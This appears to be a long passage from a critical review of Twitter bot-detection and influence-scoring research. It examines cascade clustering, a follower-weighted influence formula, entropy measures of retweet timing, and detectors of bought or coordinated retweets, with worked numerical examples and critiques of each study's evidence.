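| More influential | 8 | 92 | 100 |

Both of the paper's observations would hold. Four-fifths of the bots would be in the less influential cluster, and accounts in the influential cluster would be half as likely to be bots (8% against 16%). But treating everyone in the less influential cluster as a bot would be wrong for 168 of its 200 members. The precision would be 16% and the F1 score 0.27, barely better than the 0.24 from calling all 300 accounts bots. Assigning the 40 bots to clusters at random would put about 27 of them in the less influential one, compared with 32 here.

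The real numbers may be far more favourable. Training a classifier on the cascade features of some accounts and testing it on others would show whether they are, but Kong and colleagues did not do this. They report no precision, recall or error rate, so nobody can compare their result with an ordinary bot detector's.

Most accounts on Twitter were neither bots nor influential users, and an automated news feed could be both. The claim to "disentangle" the two is therefore also misleading, because it suggests that an account is one or the other.

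### How birdspotter labels bots

Birdspotter labelled the bots on the map, so the result can only be as good as its labels. The tool uses data that come with the tweets, such as the author's profile, the wording and the hashtags. It gives extra weight to hashtags that an account uses often but most others do not. Unlike Botometer, it needs no further information from Twitter, so researchers can run it on old collections of tweets.

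The classifier uses XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors in the earlier ones. The trees' combined output is the bot score. In the COVID-19 data, the average score was 0.27. Most accounts scored near 0.17, and a smaller group scored high. Kong and colleagues took the high-scoring group as a sign that a fair number of bots had joined the discussion.

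When the researchers looked more closely at the data, they found that three accounts with scores of 0.83, 0.873 and 0.925, all far above the 0.6 threshold, were probably people. The self-declared bot @viriyabot scored only 0.634, so any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag those three accounts.

Birdspotter lets users correct such errors. The researchers labelled the three accounts as human and continued training the classifier with those labels, after which the scores fell to 0.296, 0.375 and 0.559. This is a weak test because the classifier had just been trained on the same three accounts. Retraining on a few humans and no bots might also lower the scores of real bots, and the paper does not report whether other accounts' scores changed.

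Nobody can calculate a false positive rate from these cases either, because Kong and colleagues do not report how many accounts they examined or whether any of the three were on the map. But with perhaps a few dozen bots among 300 accounts, a handful of wrong labels could noticeably change how the bots divide between the clusters.

### Why the pattern is still informative

The best argument for the demonstration is that the bot scores and the cascade features come from largely different information. Birdspotter scores an account based on how it presents itself and what it writes, while the cascade features describe what happened after it posted. Neither t-SNE nor the Hawkes model used the bot scores, so the procedure did not force the bots into one part of the map. If the two clusters were only an artifact of the plot, the bots should have been scattered across both in proportion to cluster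 size. Random labeling errors would also tend to blur a real pattern, so the true association could be stronger than the map shows.

The follower count is a weak point in this argument. It is part of the profile data that Twitter supplied with each tweet, and it probably influenced the cascade features too. If birdspotter tends to give higher bot scores to accounts with few followers, those accounts will have high bot scores and small cascades whether or not software runs them. The labelling mistakes would then fall mostly on obscure people and strengthen the apparent link between bots and low influence.

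Even if the association is real, it may reflect only how much an account's posts spread. The more ambitious idea is that bots and people differ in how their posts spread, for example in how quickly attention fades. To test this, researchers could compare bots and humans with similar follower counts and the same average cascade size, and check whether they could still tell them apart using the kernel and the time gaps. They would need hand-labelled accounts, preferably including some that had posted only a few times.

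The original tweets are a poor basis for such a test because a fresh download would also lack accounts Twitter has suspended since 2020, which are among those a bot researcher would most want to see.

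## The 2016 debate study, where bots were more influential

Three years before *Evently*, members of the same research group reported the opposite pattern. Rizoiu and colleagues studied Twitter during the first televised debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump and found that bots were on average 2.5 times as influential as people. The COVID-19 demonstration used a version of this study's influence score.

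The researchers collected every tweet that contained at least one of eight hashtags, such as #DebateNight and #Trump2016, between 8.45pm and 10.45pm Eastern time on 26 September 2016. This gave them 6,498,818 tweets by 1,451,388 users, including 200,191 cascades of at least three tweets. Because they collected the tweets on the night, the data include accounts that Twitter later suspended. But a tweet posted at 10.30pm had only fifteen minutes to attract reshares before collection stopped.

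More than half of the users (55%) never started a cascade, but the influence score can still describe those who reshared.

### How the influence score works

A tweet's influence is the expected number of later reshares that it brings about, either directly or through other people's reshares. Since Twitter does not record who reshared from whom, the first step is to estimate the probability that reshare j came from each earlier tweet i:

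pᵢⱼ = mᵢ e^(−r(tⱼ − tᵢ)) / (sum of mₖ e^(−r(tⱼ − tₖ)) over all earlier tweets k)

Here mᵢ is the follower count of the account that posted tweet i, and r sets how fast a tweet's weight decays over time. In Hawkes process terms, pᵢⱼ is the share of the intensity at time tⱼ that comes from event i, assuming an exponential kernel and weights proportional to follower counts.

Rizoiu and colleagues set r to 0.00068 per second, which halves a tweet's weight every 17 minutes. They chose this value because it best predicted who followed whom in 20 real cascades. They therefore assume that people reshare from accounts they follow. An appendix gives the value as 0.00062, which makes little difference.

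Suppose that Gus, who has 100 followers, posts a tweet. Hana, who has 900, reshares it after 600 seconds, and Ivo reshares it after 1,200. Hana can only have got it from Gus, but Ivo has two possible sources:

| Possible source | Followers | Age of tweet when Ivo reshares | Recency weight | Followers × weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | 100 | 1,200 seconds | 0.442 | 44.2 | 6.9% |
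| Hana | 900 | 600 seconds | 0.665 | 598.5 | 93.1% |

The second step adds up the indirect effects. Let I(i, j) be the influence of tweet i on tweet j, with I(i, i) = 1. Then

I(i, j) = sum of I(i, k) × pₖⱼ over all tweets k from i to j − 1

Each term covers the case where tweet i influenced tweet k and k was the direct source of tweet j. Processing the tweets in time order accounts for all (n − 1)! possible trees without listing them. The calculation took 34 seconds for a cascade of 1,000 tweets on an ordinary computer.

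Gus's influence on Hana is 1. His influence on Ivo is also 1, the sum of 0.069 from the direct route and 1 × 0.931 from the route through Hana. Hana's influence on Ivo is 0.931. The total scores are therefore 2 for Gus, 0.931 for Hana and 0 for Ivo.

An account's influence score is the average over all its tweets, including reshares, so posting a lot does not raise it. However, an appendix describes the score as a sum, which would favour very active accounts. The bots in this study were more active than the people.

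Gus gets full credit for every reshare because every possible path leads back to him. For accounts that only write original posts, the score is therefore the average number of reshares per post, which also determines the branching factor. The guess about the tree affects only the resharers' credit.

### The squared probability

*Birdspotter* (Ram, Kong and Rizoiu, 2021), the paper on the tool that labelled the COVID-19 accounts, gives the recursion above. *Conductance and influence-capital* (Ram and Rizoiu, 2026) also gives it as the 2018 method. But the 2018 paper itself has pₖⱼ² where the later papers have pₖⱼ. With the square, Gus's influence on Ivo is 0.069² + 0.931², or 0.87. Gus's total falls to 1.87 and Hana's to 0.87.

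The square comes from using the same probability twice. The derivation weights each possible tree by its probability, then weights each link in that tree by the link's probability again. This looks like double counting, because once a tree is given, its links are certain.

The difference is small for Gus but can be huge in a large cascade. Suppose 1,000 people reshare a post within a few seconds, and they and the author all have the same number of followers. The post's influence is 1,000 without the square, but with it the influence stays below 2.7 however many people reshare, because the source of each reshare is so uncertain. An author with far more followers than all the resharers combined would still score close to 1,000. If the software behind the published results also used the square, the scores favoured accounts with many followers far more than the definition of influence implies.

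The appendix to *Birdspotter* makes another change by counting each tweet's influence on itself, which adds 1 to every score. The order of accounts stays the same, but the ratios between their scores shrink. For example, scores of 0.2 and 0.5 differ by a factor of 2.5, but they become 1.2 and 1.5, which differ by a factor of 1.25. Statements such as "2.5 times as influential" therefore cannot be compared between versions.

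### Tests against a simulation and against people

Nobody knows the true influence of real Twitter users, so Rizoiu and colleagues tested the influence score on simulated ones. They created a network of 1,000 users with random follow links and simulated 1,000 cascades that all began with the same user. Each link had a random delay, and the post reached each user by the fastest route. They then counted how many users received the post through any given user. The rank correlation between these counts and the influence scores was 0.88.

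This shows that the method can recover influence without data on the tree, at least when its assumptions hold. In the simulation, posts travelled only along follow links, whereas on debate night people could also find tweets by searching for a hashtag. The simulation's random links also gave users roughly similar numbers of followers, unlike on Twitter. Some agreement between the score and the true count was almost guaranteed, because users who receive a post early have more people after them, which raises both.

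Ram and Rizoiu later compared the score with human judgement. Paid online workers chose the more influential user in pairs of Twitter profiles, and their answers produced a ranking of 500 people and organisations who had discussed the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The score, without the square, matched this ranking better than retweet counts or PageRank, a measure of position in the follower network. A newer version that also accounts for how similarly two users write matched it more closely still.

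The workers used profiles and recent tweets to judge how influential someone appeared to be, not what that person's posts had caused. Their ranking also suggested that follower counts overstate the influence of the most-followed accounts, which is a concern for a score that divides credit in proportion to followers.

### Bots against likely humans

Rizoiu and colleagues got their bot scores from Botometer in July 2017, ten months after the debate. They checked 100 accounts with scores above 0.5 by hand and found several people among them. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduced the errors by 3%. They then compared four groups:

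| Group | Rule | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Likely humans | bot score of 0.2 or less | 499,822 |
| Protected | profile hidden from the public | 45,316 |
| Suspended | suspended by Twitter before July 2017 | 10,162 |
| Bots | bot score of 0.6 or more | 17,561 |

The average bot had 2.5 times the influence score of the average likely human (p = 0.0025, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large). Suspended accounts, many of which were probably bots, also scored higher than the likely humans and the protected accounts.

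About 61% of the users are in none of these groups, mostly because their bot scores were between 0.2 and 0.6. The study compared bots with the third of users who looked least like bots. Highly influential users had bot scores across most of the range, so leaving out the middle probably removed many influential people and organisations from the human group. Bots might have had a smaller advantage, or none, over everyone else combined.

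The gap may also come from followers, since the average bot had ten times as many as the average human. A larger audience can produce more reshares, but the formula also gives accounts with more followers more credit for the same cascade. If Hana had 90 followers instead of 900 and everything else in the cascade stayed the same, the probability that she was Ivo's source, and therefore her influence, would fall from 0.93 to 0.58. With the square, her influence would fall from 0.87 to 0.33.

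In the squared version, ten times the followers gives Hana 2.6 times the influence. That this is close to the study's 2.5 is a coincidence, but the example shows that the formula alone can create a gap of that size. Botometer also uses an account's contacts and activity, so the bot score and the influence score may not be fully independent.

The score's most extreme results depend on the same assumption. The actor Seth MacFarlane, with 10.8 million followers, and the comedian Michael Ian Black, with 2.1 million, started no cascades in the data, yet both ranked in the top 0.01% for influence because of what they reshared. If MacFarlane reshares a tweet by someone with 10,000 followers, the formula gives him more than 99% of the credit for the next reshare. That may often be right, but the data don't show whether the next person saw his reshare.

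The study also found that pro-Republican bots were on average twice as influential as pro-Democrat ones (p = 0.0096). Few bots used partisan hashtags consistently enough to be classified, so the comparison covers only 250 pro-Republican and 185 pro-Democrat bots. Pro-Republican accounts made up 57.5% of these bots and 55.1% of the classified likely humans, a gap that chance could easily produce in a sample of 435 bots. The most influential users overall were more likely to be pro-Democrat, which the researchers attributed to the many public figures who supported Clinton.

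### A few popular bots and many ignored ones

The average bot had ten times as many followers as the average human, but the median bot had only 190, compared with 253 for the median human. Rizoiu and colleagues wrote that some bots had very large followings, "but most are simply ignored".

A few very influential bots could help explain why this study's result differs from the COVID-19 map, where most bots were on the less influential side. Suppose 100 people each have an influence score of 1. Of 100 bots, 98 have a score of 0.5 and two have a score of 100.5. The bots' average is 2.5, even though 98 of them are less influential than every person. Kong and colleagues looked at where most of the bots were on the map, while Rizoiu and colleagues compared averages, which a few popular accounts can raise sharply. The debate paper gives medians for followers but not for influence, so this explanation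 is likely but unconfirmed.

The two studies also compared bots with very different groups of users. The likely humans in the debate study included hundreds of thousands of ordinary viewers, and 72.3% of the users who started a cascade received no retweets. The humans on the COVID-19 map were all heavy posters on the topic. The same bot could therefore seem influential compared with an ordinary viewer but insignificant compared with a newspaper.

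A small group of accounts with almost no followers but many reshares matters more for detecting inauthentic amplification than the averages do. One account with two followers reached the top 1% for influence with a single tweet that received 18 retweets. Another had no followers and started a cascade of 58 tweets. Of the accounts in both the bottom 1% for followers and the top 1% for influence, half had very high bot scores or had been suspended by the time of the study, although bots and suspended accounts made up only about 2% of all users.

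This is a much stronger association than the 2.5-fold difference in averages, and it makes sense because an author without followers needs some other way to reach resharers. Some may buy reshares. Others may be found through hashtag searches, especially during a debate that millions of people are discussing. This may explain some of the half that had neither been suspended nor received a very high bot score. Rizoiu and colleagues do not report how many accounts were in this group. Low follower counts may also have raised some of the bot scores, though Twitter's suspensions are separate evidence that something was wrong.

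### The Italian election, where the leading "bots" were newspapers and politicians

The popular bots might be mainly news media and politicians' public profiles. In a study of the Italian general election of March 2018, these made up most of the nine accounts classified as bots among the ten with the most interactions. The study, *Influence of augmented humans in online interactions during voting events* (Stella, Cristoforetti and De Domenico, 2018), collected 966,483 tweets by 194,273 users and classified 13.4% of the users as bots. It found that bots were almost twice as central in the network as humans.

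The classifier was a neural network that used ten facts from each profile, including the number of followers, the number of posts and whether Twitter had verified the account. It was more than 90% accurate on accounts held back from its training data. That figure is weak evidence of its accuracy on newspapers and party leaders if the labelled collections contained few of them. The classifier seems to have classified many professionally run accounts as bots, though some of them may well have used automation.

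Stella and colleagues also sorted accounts by how their cascades grew. They divided each cascade's size by its duration to get a growth rate, and plotted this against the author's followers:

| | Slow cascades | Fast cascades |
|---|---|---|
| Many followers | broadcasters | influentials |
| Few followers | common users | hidden influentials |

Bots were mostly broadcasters, such as news media, or influentials, such as political leaders. Both categories require many followers, and the classifier used follower counts to identify bots, so the finding that bots had large followings may be partly circular. The difference in speed is more informative because the classifier had no data on cascades. However, that difference was between news outlets and politicians, and the study had labelled both as bots.

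The study focused on "augmented humans", people who supposedly used bots to increase their influence. To find them, the researchers kept only pairs of users linked by both a retweet and a mention or reply, in at least one direction. They classed a human as augmented if they had at least three such contacts and at least half of those were bots. 1,010 accounts met this definition. But if newspapers and politicians are counted as bots, a reader who often retweets and replies to them would qualify without controlling any automated accounts.

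The account that the researchers call User01 is a much more convincing case. It had fewer than 100 followers but started the largest cascade in the data. It interacted with 2,700 accounts classified as bots and only 55 classified as humans, and the bots formed a star around it. The mismatch between followers and reshares is the same as in the debate data, but here there is also evidence of who did the resharing. The researchers did not establish who controlled the 2,700 accounts, but ordinary readers would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

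### @TEN_GOP and @Jenn_Abrams

The Italian researchers' training data included 389 Russian trolls labelled as bots. The same confusion of trolls with bots appears in the debate paper's description of @TEN_GOP and @Jenn_Abrams. Official evidence indicates that people ran both accounts.

Robert Mueller's report for the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) lists both among the "individualized accounts" of the Internet Research Agency. The agency called the employees who ran its accounts "specialists". According to the agency's manual, quoted by the Department of Justice, their work on Twitter included talking to real users "in real time". The agency also ran a separate network of automated accounts to amplify existing content. DFRLab's *Russian Interference* reports that Twitter, after its own investigation, confirmed in 2018 that the Russian operation ran @Jenn_Abrams.

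Twitter also distinguished the agency from Russian automation in general, linking 3,814 accounts to the agency and identifying 50,258 automated accounts connected to the Russian government. In the ten weeks before the election, the agency's accounts posted 175,993 tweets, or about 46 each. This average is less than one tweet a day, so a rule based on posting frequency would have missed most of the agency's accounts.

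At least part of the two personas' audience was real. Donald Trump Jr. retweeted @TEN_GOP several times, and others in the campaign, including Eric Trump and Kellyanne Conway, retweeted or cited it. Michael Flynn Jr. retweeted @Jenn_Abrams. Cascades that include such people would resemble those of a successful American commentator, because the people resharing the posts were real and believed the author was too. Even a perfect measure of influence would have ranked both accounts highly without showing that the personas were fake.

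Reshares also left out much of the reaction to tweets. In April 2017, @Jenn_Abrams tweeted that the American Civil War had been about money, not slavery. By 10 May, according to DFRLab, the tweet had 461 retweets and more than 3,700 replies, some of which drew tens of thousands of reactions. Its reshare cascade would include the retweets but not the replies.

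## The 2011 entropy study of automatic retweeting

Ghosh, Surachawala and Lerman (2011), in *Entropy-based Classification of 'Retweeting' Activity on Twitter*, classified the spread of a link using only two numbers, one for the gaps between posts and one for how evenly the posts were divided among accounts. They came much closer to testing whether timing can separate software from people without follower counts or text, which the later COVID-19 demonstration and debate study did not test.

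The 2011 study classified links rather than accounts. For each link, it collected the tweets that contained it and counted every tweet after the first as a retweet, even if its author had never seen the earlier ones. If two strangers read the same article and each tweet its link, their tweets therefore belong to the same sequence, even though they are not part of the same reshare cascade.

### Time-interval entropy and user entropy

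Entropy measures how varied a set of values is. It is zero when all the values are the same and highest when they all differ. Time-interval entropy applies this to the gaps between successive retweets:

time-interval entropy = −Σ p(Δt) log p(Δt)

Here p(Δt) is the share of gaps that last exactly Δt seconds, and the sum runs over all the gap lengths that occur. User entropy has the same form:

user entropy = −Σ p(f) log p(f)

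where p(f) is the share of retweets that come from account f. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

Two hypothetical links each have nine retweets, and so eight time gaps between consecutive retweets. The first advertises a ringtone shop, and two accounts retweet it using scheduling software. The second leads to a news story, and nine people retweet it once each.

| | Ringtone advertisement | News story |
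|---|---|---|
| Gaps in seconds | 600, 600, 600, 601, 600, 600, 601, 600 | 5, 12, 12, 40, 95, 310, 1,150, 4,200 |
| Retweets per account | 6 and 3 | 1 each |
| Time-interval entropy | 0.81 bits | 2.75 bits |
| User entropy | 0.92 bits | 3.17 bits |

Three-quarters of the advertisement's gaps last 600 seconds and a quarter last 601, so its time-interval entropy is −(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25) = 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81. The news story has six gap lengths that occur once and one that occurs twice, so its time-interval entropy is 6 × (1/8 × 3) + (1/4 × 2) = 2.75. User entropy is 0.92 for the advertisement, whose two users have shares of 2/3 and 1/3, and log₂ 9, or 3.17, for the news story, whose nine users have equal shares.

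The formula depends only on whether gaps are equal, not on how close they are. If the advertiser adds a small random delay, the gaps might become 571, 588, 596, 603, 607, 615, 622 and 640 seconds. A new advertisement still appears about every ten minutes, but because all eight gaps differ, the entropy rises to 3 bits, higher than for the news story.

Popularity also affects both numbers. The highest possible entropy is about 6.6 bits for 100 values and 10 bits for 1,000. If every account posts a link only once, the user entropy is the logarithm of the number of retweets. Ghosh and colleagues did not correct for this, so they were partly measuring how many people had posted the link.

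### How the researchers labelled 687 links

The tweets came from three weeks in autumn 2010. Ghosh and colleagues first collected tweets that contained links, using a Twitter feed that carried 20–30% of all activity, then used Twitter's search service to retrieve the remaining tweets for each link. Of 70,343 links, they kept 687 that had at least 100 retweets and came from users who had posted at least two such links.

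They then examined the content behind each link and labelled it by hand. They put news and blogs in a single category because people responded to both in the same way. Campaigns had a recognisable agenda, such as politics or animal rights, and advertisements included any link that the same users posted repeatedly. "Parasitic" advertisements were messages that a web service sent from a user's account when the user logged in, such as an invitation to join a chat on Tinychat.

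The last category, automatic activity, covered links that spread mainly through Twitterfeed and similar services, which tweet every new item from a website for a subscriber. The researchers identified these links by the source line, which at the time named the program behind each tweet. These labels are a good test of a timing method because they do not depend on timing. The labelling would be harder to repeat today. Newsweek reported in December 2022 that Twitter had stopped displaying the source line, although one user could still find it in the developer data.

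The researchers then used two standard classifiers to predict the labels from the two entropies. The nearest-neighbour method gives a link the most common label among the three training links with the most similar entropies. The support vector machine draws curved boundaries between the categories. In each of ten rounds, the researchers trained both classifiers on 90% of the links and tested them on the rest.

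| Category | Links | F1, nearest neighbours | F1, support vector machine | F1 from giving every link this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic activity | 26 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| News and blogs | 455 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Advertisements and promotions | 179 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Campaigns | 13 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Parasitic advertisements | 14 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.04 |

The score for news and blogs is less impressive than it looks, since those two categories made up two-thirds of the sample. The score for automatic activity is excellent but rests on only 26 links. It corresponds to a nearest-neighbour classifier finding 24 of them with no false alarms and a support vector machine finding 23.

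How the researchers chose the links may also have made the test easier. The users who posted them each had at least two popular links, so a story in the test set could have a close match in the training set, from the same website and tweeted by the same subscribers. Ghosh and colleagues do not report how many websites the 26 automatic links came from.

Still, when a clustering program sorted the links into nine groups by their entropies, without using labels, one group contained 23 of the 26 automatic links and nothing else. The program split news and blogs into several groups, which the researchers interpreted largely as different levels of popularity.

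### TechCrunch readers and Justin Bieber fans

The automatic links had low time-interval entropy and high user entropy, which means many accounts posted the same link at almost the same moment. If nine Twitterfeed subscribers tweet a story in the same second, all eight gaps between tweets are zero. The time-interval entropy is then 0, and the user entropy is 3.17.

Several of these links led to genuine stories on the technology site TechCrunch, which had done nothing dishonest. Many Twitter users had subscribed to its feed through Twitterfeed, partly to make their accounts look more active. The stories that fell into the automatic group were those that hardly anyone else had retweeted. A more interesting TechCrunch story would have had the same automatic retweets, but people would also have retweeted it at irregular intervals, raising its entropy.

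A Justin Bieber fan site produced the same pattern. It asked fans to register their Twitter accounts, then used Twitterfeed to post news about the singer from all of them at once. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that automated retweets from many different users may mean that the accounts have been compromised, but these fans had volunteered theirs. The two entropies cannot distinguish such volunteers from subscribers to a technology feed or victims of hacking. Accounts in all three groups post automatically, but only hacking necessarily involves deceit.

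Links can also collect thousands of retweets without any sign of automation. In one animal-rights campaign, three users retweeted the same link more than 3,000 times. The time between retweets varied as widely as it did for a news story, which the researchers took as evidence that the three were retweeting by hand. The campaign was still detectable from its low user entropy, which depends only on how often each account appears and not on timing. With three accounts, user entropy cannot exceed 1.6 bits, whereas 3,000 retweets from 3,000 different people would give 11.6.

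### A gap of 604 seconds

About 28% of the gaps between posts of one Japanese advertiser's link were exactly 604 seconds. Two accounts made most of the posts. The repeated gap is strong evidence of a timer. Some accounts on X still repost the same item at the same time every day, which produces a similar peak at around 86,400 seconds.

However, entropy can hide such a peak. If a link has 1,000 gaps, of which 280 last 604 seconds and the other 720 are all different, its time-interval entropy is 7.7 bits out of a possible 10, which is higher than any link with 100 gaps can reach. A chart of the gap lengths would reveal the timer immediately, and Ghosh and colleagues used such charts to describe this case.

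The parasitic advertisements show another limit, which is that timing can reveal software that decides when to post but helps little when a person triggers the post and software does the rest. Tinychat's software wrote and sent the messages, but each one went out when a person logged in, so the gaps between them reflected human habits. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that these advertisements take on the characteristics of the accounts that host them.

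### Successful promotion looked like news

Marina Silva, a Brazilian politician, posted the same link every day for four days through Hootsuite, a program for managing social media accounts. Each time interest faded, her new post revived it. Some dedicated supporters retweeted the link repeatedly, but many other people retweeted it too. Both the time gaps between retweets and the spread of retweets across users resembled those of a news story.

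Ghosh and colleagues found that successful campaigns and advertisements were "indistinguishable from newsworthy content". This follows from the two measures, because both entropies are high once enough people post a link at times of their own choosing, whatever the link leads to and however its promotion began. When the researchers limited the clustering program to five groups, the largest contained 272 news and blog links, but also 22 advertisements, five of the 13 campaigns and half of the parasitic advertisements.

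News and blog links could also be mistaken for advertising. Another of the five groups contained 85 advertisements, seven campaigns and 49 news or blog links, so treating the whole group as advertising would have been right only 60% of the time. According to Ghosh and colleagues, blog posts by little-known performers tended to have low user entropy because the performers or a few devoted followers did much of the retweeting.

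This is a serious weakness for detecting inauthentic amplification, because the campaigns that escape detection are the successful ones. The study also describes companies that paid ordinary users to tweet advertisements from their own accounts. One service offered to post a client's message two to six times a day for 30 days, through accounts with a combined 170,000 followers. If those posts set off enough genuine retweets, the link's entropy measurements would move closer to those of news stories, even though the first posts were paid for.

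### From links to accounts

A high score for recognising automatic links does not measure how well timing identifies automatic accounts, because a TechCrunch subscriber might write most of their tweets by hand and automate only the technology news. In *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts*, Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2012) applied entropy to the gaps between each account's own tweets. They labelled 6,000 accounts by hand, with equal numbers of humans, bots and "cyborgs", their term for accounts that mix human and automated posting.

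Their version first sorts the gaps into ranges, then measures how hard it is to predict the next gap from the ones before. An account that alternates between gaps of 60 and 600 seconds has an ordinary entropy of 1 bit, but anyone who knows the last gap can predict the next one with certainty, so the conditional entropy is 0. If the ranges are wide enough, a random delay of a few seconds would not move a gap into a different range.

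Used alone, this feature classified 82.8% of the accounts correctly, more than any other single feature; guessing would get 33%. It needed more than 100 tweets per account. Like the 2011 study, it detected automation whatever its purpose, including legitimate news feeds. A recent example is @FoxNews. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) reports repetitive, automated patterns in that account's posts.

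Timing can also separate one group of people from another. In *Scaling-Laws of Human Broadcast Communication*, Tavares and Faisal (2013) used the gaps between tweets and the time of day to classify personal accounts, corporate accounts and known bots with 75.8% accuracy. With the bots removed, they could tell personal from corporate accounts 84.6% of the time. People run corporate accounts, even if some schedule their tweets, so an unusual rhythm may come from a company's staff rather than a bot.

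Two studies of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, reach different conclusions about what irregular timing means. Both use the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) reasoned that agents normally wake on a timer, so irregular posting is a sign that a human was prompting the agent. Promotional language and similar markers had no significant association with timing, so regularity again did not indicate an account's purpose.

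*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) found that 99 of the 100 most active agents still posting had irregular gaps between their posts and comments, and concluded that they were automated. They posted or commented in rapid bursts and then went quiet, and about a quarter of the gaps lasted less than a second. The studies used different samples, and Li left out comments, but the bursts alone show that irregular gaps do not mean that an account is run by a human.

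Entropy handles such bursts better. Seven gaps of zero seconds followed by one of an hour have a coefficient of variation of about 2.6, far above Li's threshold of 1 for human influence, but their time-interval entropy is only 0.54 bits, lower than for the ringtone advertisement. However, Giatsoglou, Chatzakou and colleagues warn in *Retweeting activity on Twitter* (2015) that fraudsters may be able to manipulate time stamps easily. Later detectors, including theirs, also compare the resharing accounts with one another.

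## Detecting bought and automated retweets

Posting at regular intervals is easy to spot in one account, but someone who runs hundreds of accounts can give each one irregular gaps between posts. Between 2015 and 2020, several research groups therefore looked for similarity between the cascades that one author receives or between the habits of many resharers. They assumed that accounts under one operator repeat the same patterns more than real people do.

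*Blackmarket-driven Collusion on Online Media* (Dutta and Chakraborty, 2020) describes two kinds of services that provide retweets on demand. Some sell retweets for money, usually from accounts that the seller controls. Others run on credits, which customers earn by retweeting one another's posts and spend on retweets of their own posts. These retweets come from other customers, most of them real people.

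### Comparing an author's cascades

ND-Sync, a 2015 detector by Giatsoglou, Chatzakou and colleagues, looks for users who obtain fake retweets. Their paper, *ND-SYNC*, gives the example of a user called John whose post gets 3,000 retweets in ten minutes. He may just have written a good post, but it becomes suspicious if roughly the same 3,000 people retweet his next five posts just as quickly.

An honest author's retweet cascades vary because some posts are more interesting than others, readers are asleep at some hours, and an account with a large following occasionally retweets a post. A buyer may order the same number of retweets each time, and the seller's software delivers them in much the same way.

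ND-Sync describes each cascade by seven numbers. For Ana's cascade, whose five reshares came 40, 120, 130, 150 and 540 seconds after her post, they are:

| Feature | Ana's cascade |
|---|---|
| Number of retweets | 5 |
| Time to the first retweet | 40 seconds |
| Time from the first retweet to the last | 500 seconds |
| Time until half of the retweets had arrived | 130 seconds |
| Time until three-quarters had arrived | 150 seconds |
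| Average deviation of the gaps from their mean | 132.5 seconds |
| Interquartile range of the gaps | 140 seconds |

The program divides each feature into ranges that double in width, such as 32 to 64 seconds and 64 to 128 seconds. The ranges for several features together form a grid, and two cascades match if they fall in the same cell. An author's synchrony is the share of pairs of cascades that match. If all ten of an author's cascades are in one cell, all 45 pairs match and the synchrony is 1. If five are in one cell, three in another and two in a third, 14 pairs match and the synchrony is 0.31. First retweets after 70 and 120 seconds fall in the same range, so these ranges, like those of Chu and colleagues, absorb small random delays.

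If most cascades on Twitter fall in a few cells, an honest author's cascades will often match one another too. ND-Sync therefore subtracts from each author's synchrony the lowest value possible for an author whose cascades overlap with everyone else's to the same degree. It repeats the calculation for all 127 combinations of the seven features and flags authors whose scores are far from those of the majority. The method needs no labelled examples, text, profiles or follower lists, but it assumes that most authors are honest.

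Giatsoglou and colleagues also built RTScope, which examines who does the retweeting. One of its measures is disparity:

disparity = sum over retweeters of (retweeter's share of the retweets)²

If four accounts each retweet an author 25 times, the disparity is 0.25, the lowest possible for four accounts. If one fan makes 97 of the 100 retweets and the other three accounts make one each, the disparity is 0.94. Honest authors had a few devoted fans who retweeted them far more than others did. Fraudulent authors' retweets were spread almost evenly across accounts, especially in their largest cascades, as expected if a seller uses all of its accounts for every big order.

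In the 2011 entropy study, the warning sign was the opposite: a few accounts did most of the retweeting. Retweeting concentrated in a few accounts can therefore come from loyal fans or spammers, and retweeting spread evenly across accounts can come from a broad audience or a botnet, a group of accounts under common control.

RTScope also found fraudulent cascades in which nearly all the retweeters followed one another, probably because a script had created the accounts and linked them. In others, none of the retweeters were connected. These patterns come from only 24 authors, 13 fraudulent and 11 honest, and only five of the honest authors had more than 100,000 followers. The paper gives no error rate for telling the two groups apart.

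### Popular authors in the ND-Sync test

ND-Sync had a larger test, which came closer than any other in this early research to separating popular users from those who had faked their popularity. Giatsoglou and colleagues followed 298 users for two to six months and collected 134,022 cascades with 11.7 million retweets. They picked these users from the most retweeted users in a two-day sample of Twitter, users of typical spam words such as "followback", a website's rankings of popular accounts, and lists of accounts about European affairs and cars. They labelled 270 users as honest and 28 as fraudulent.

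With its best settings, ND-Sync classified 97% of the authors correctly, but labeling every author honest would have been 91% accurate. The F1 score of 0.82 is more informative. That score and the five reported false alarms imply that ND-Sync caught 23 of the 28 fraudulent authors, and that 23 of the 28 authors it flagged were fraudulent.

All five false alarms were media accounts or politicians. Giatsoglou and colleagues suspect that these accounts had interfered with their own retweets. That is possible, but a newspaper might also have automated subscribers that retweet every story in the same way, as TechCrunch had in 2010. Nobody checked which explanation was right. If the false alarms were real errors and one popular account in 100 bought retweets, the same error rates would give about two false alarms for every correct flag.

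The labels also leave unclear whether ND-Sync detects bought retweets. The researchers labeled an author fraudulent if the posts contained spam or empty, repetitive content and the profile was clearly invented. They would have labeled a respectable politician who bought retweets as honest and a spammer with a real following as fraudulent. The test shows that spammers' cascades resembled one another more than other authors' cascades did.

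Fraudulent authors' cascades were also larger, averaging 174 retweets against 35 for honest authors. This could explain some of the extra similarity, because the time until half of the retweets arrive depends less on chance in a large cascade than in a small one. Comparing fraudulent authors with honest authors who got as many retweets would have been a fairer test.

### Finding resharers with the same habits

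*RTBUST* (Mazza, Cresci and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that classifies the accounts that retweet posts instead of the accounts that write them. It plots each account's retweets on a separate chart, with the time of the retweet on the horizontal axis and the time of the original post on the vertical axis. A retweet cannot come before its original, so every point lies on or below the diagonal, and points close to the diagonal are quick retweets.

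| Shape on the chart | What the account does | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Points just below the diagonal, with a few short vertical "droplets" | Usually retweets within minutes, and sometimes works down a feed from new posts to old ones | Normal |
| Straight line along the diagonal | Retweets almost everything within seconds | Suspicious |
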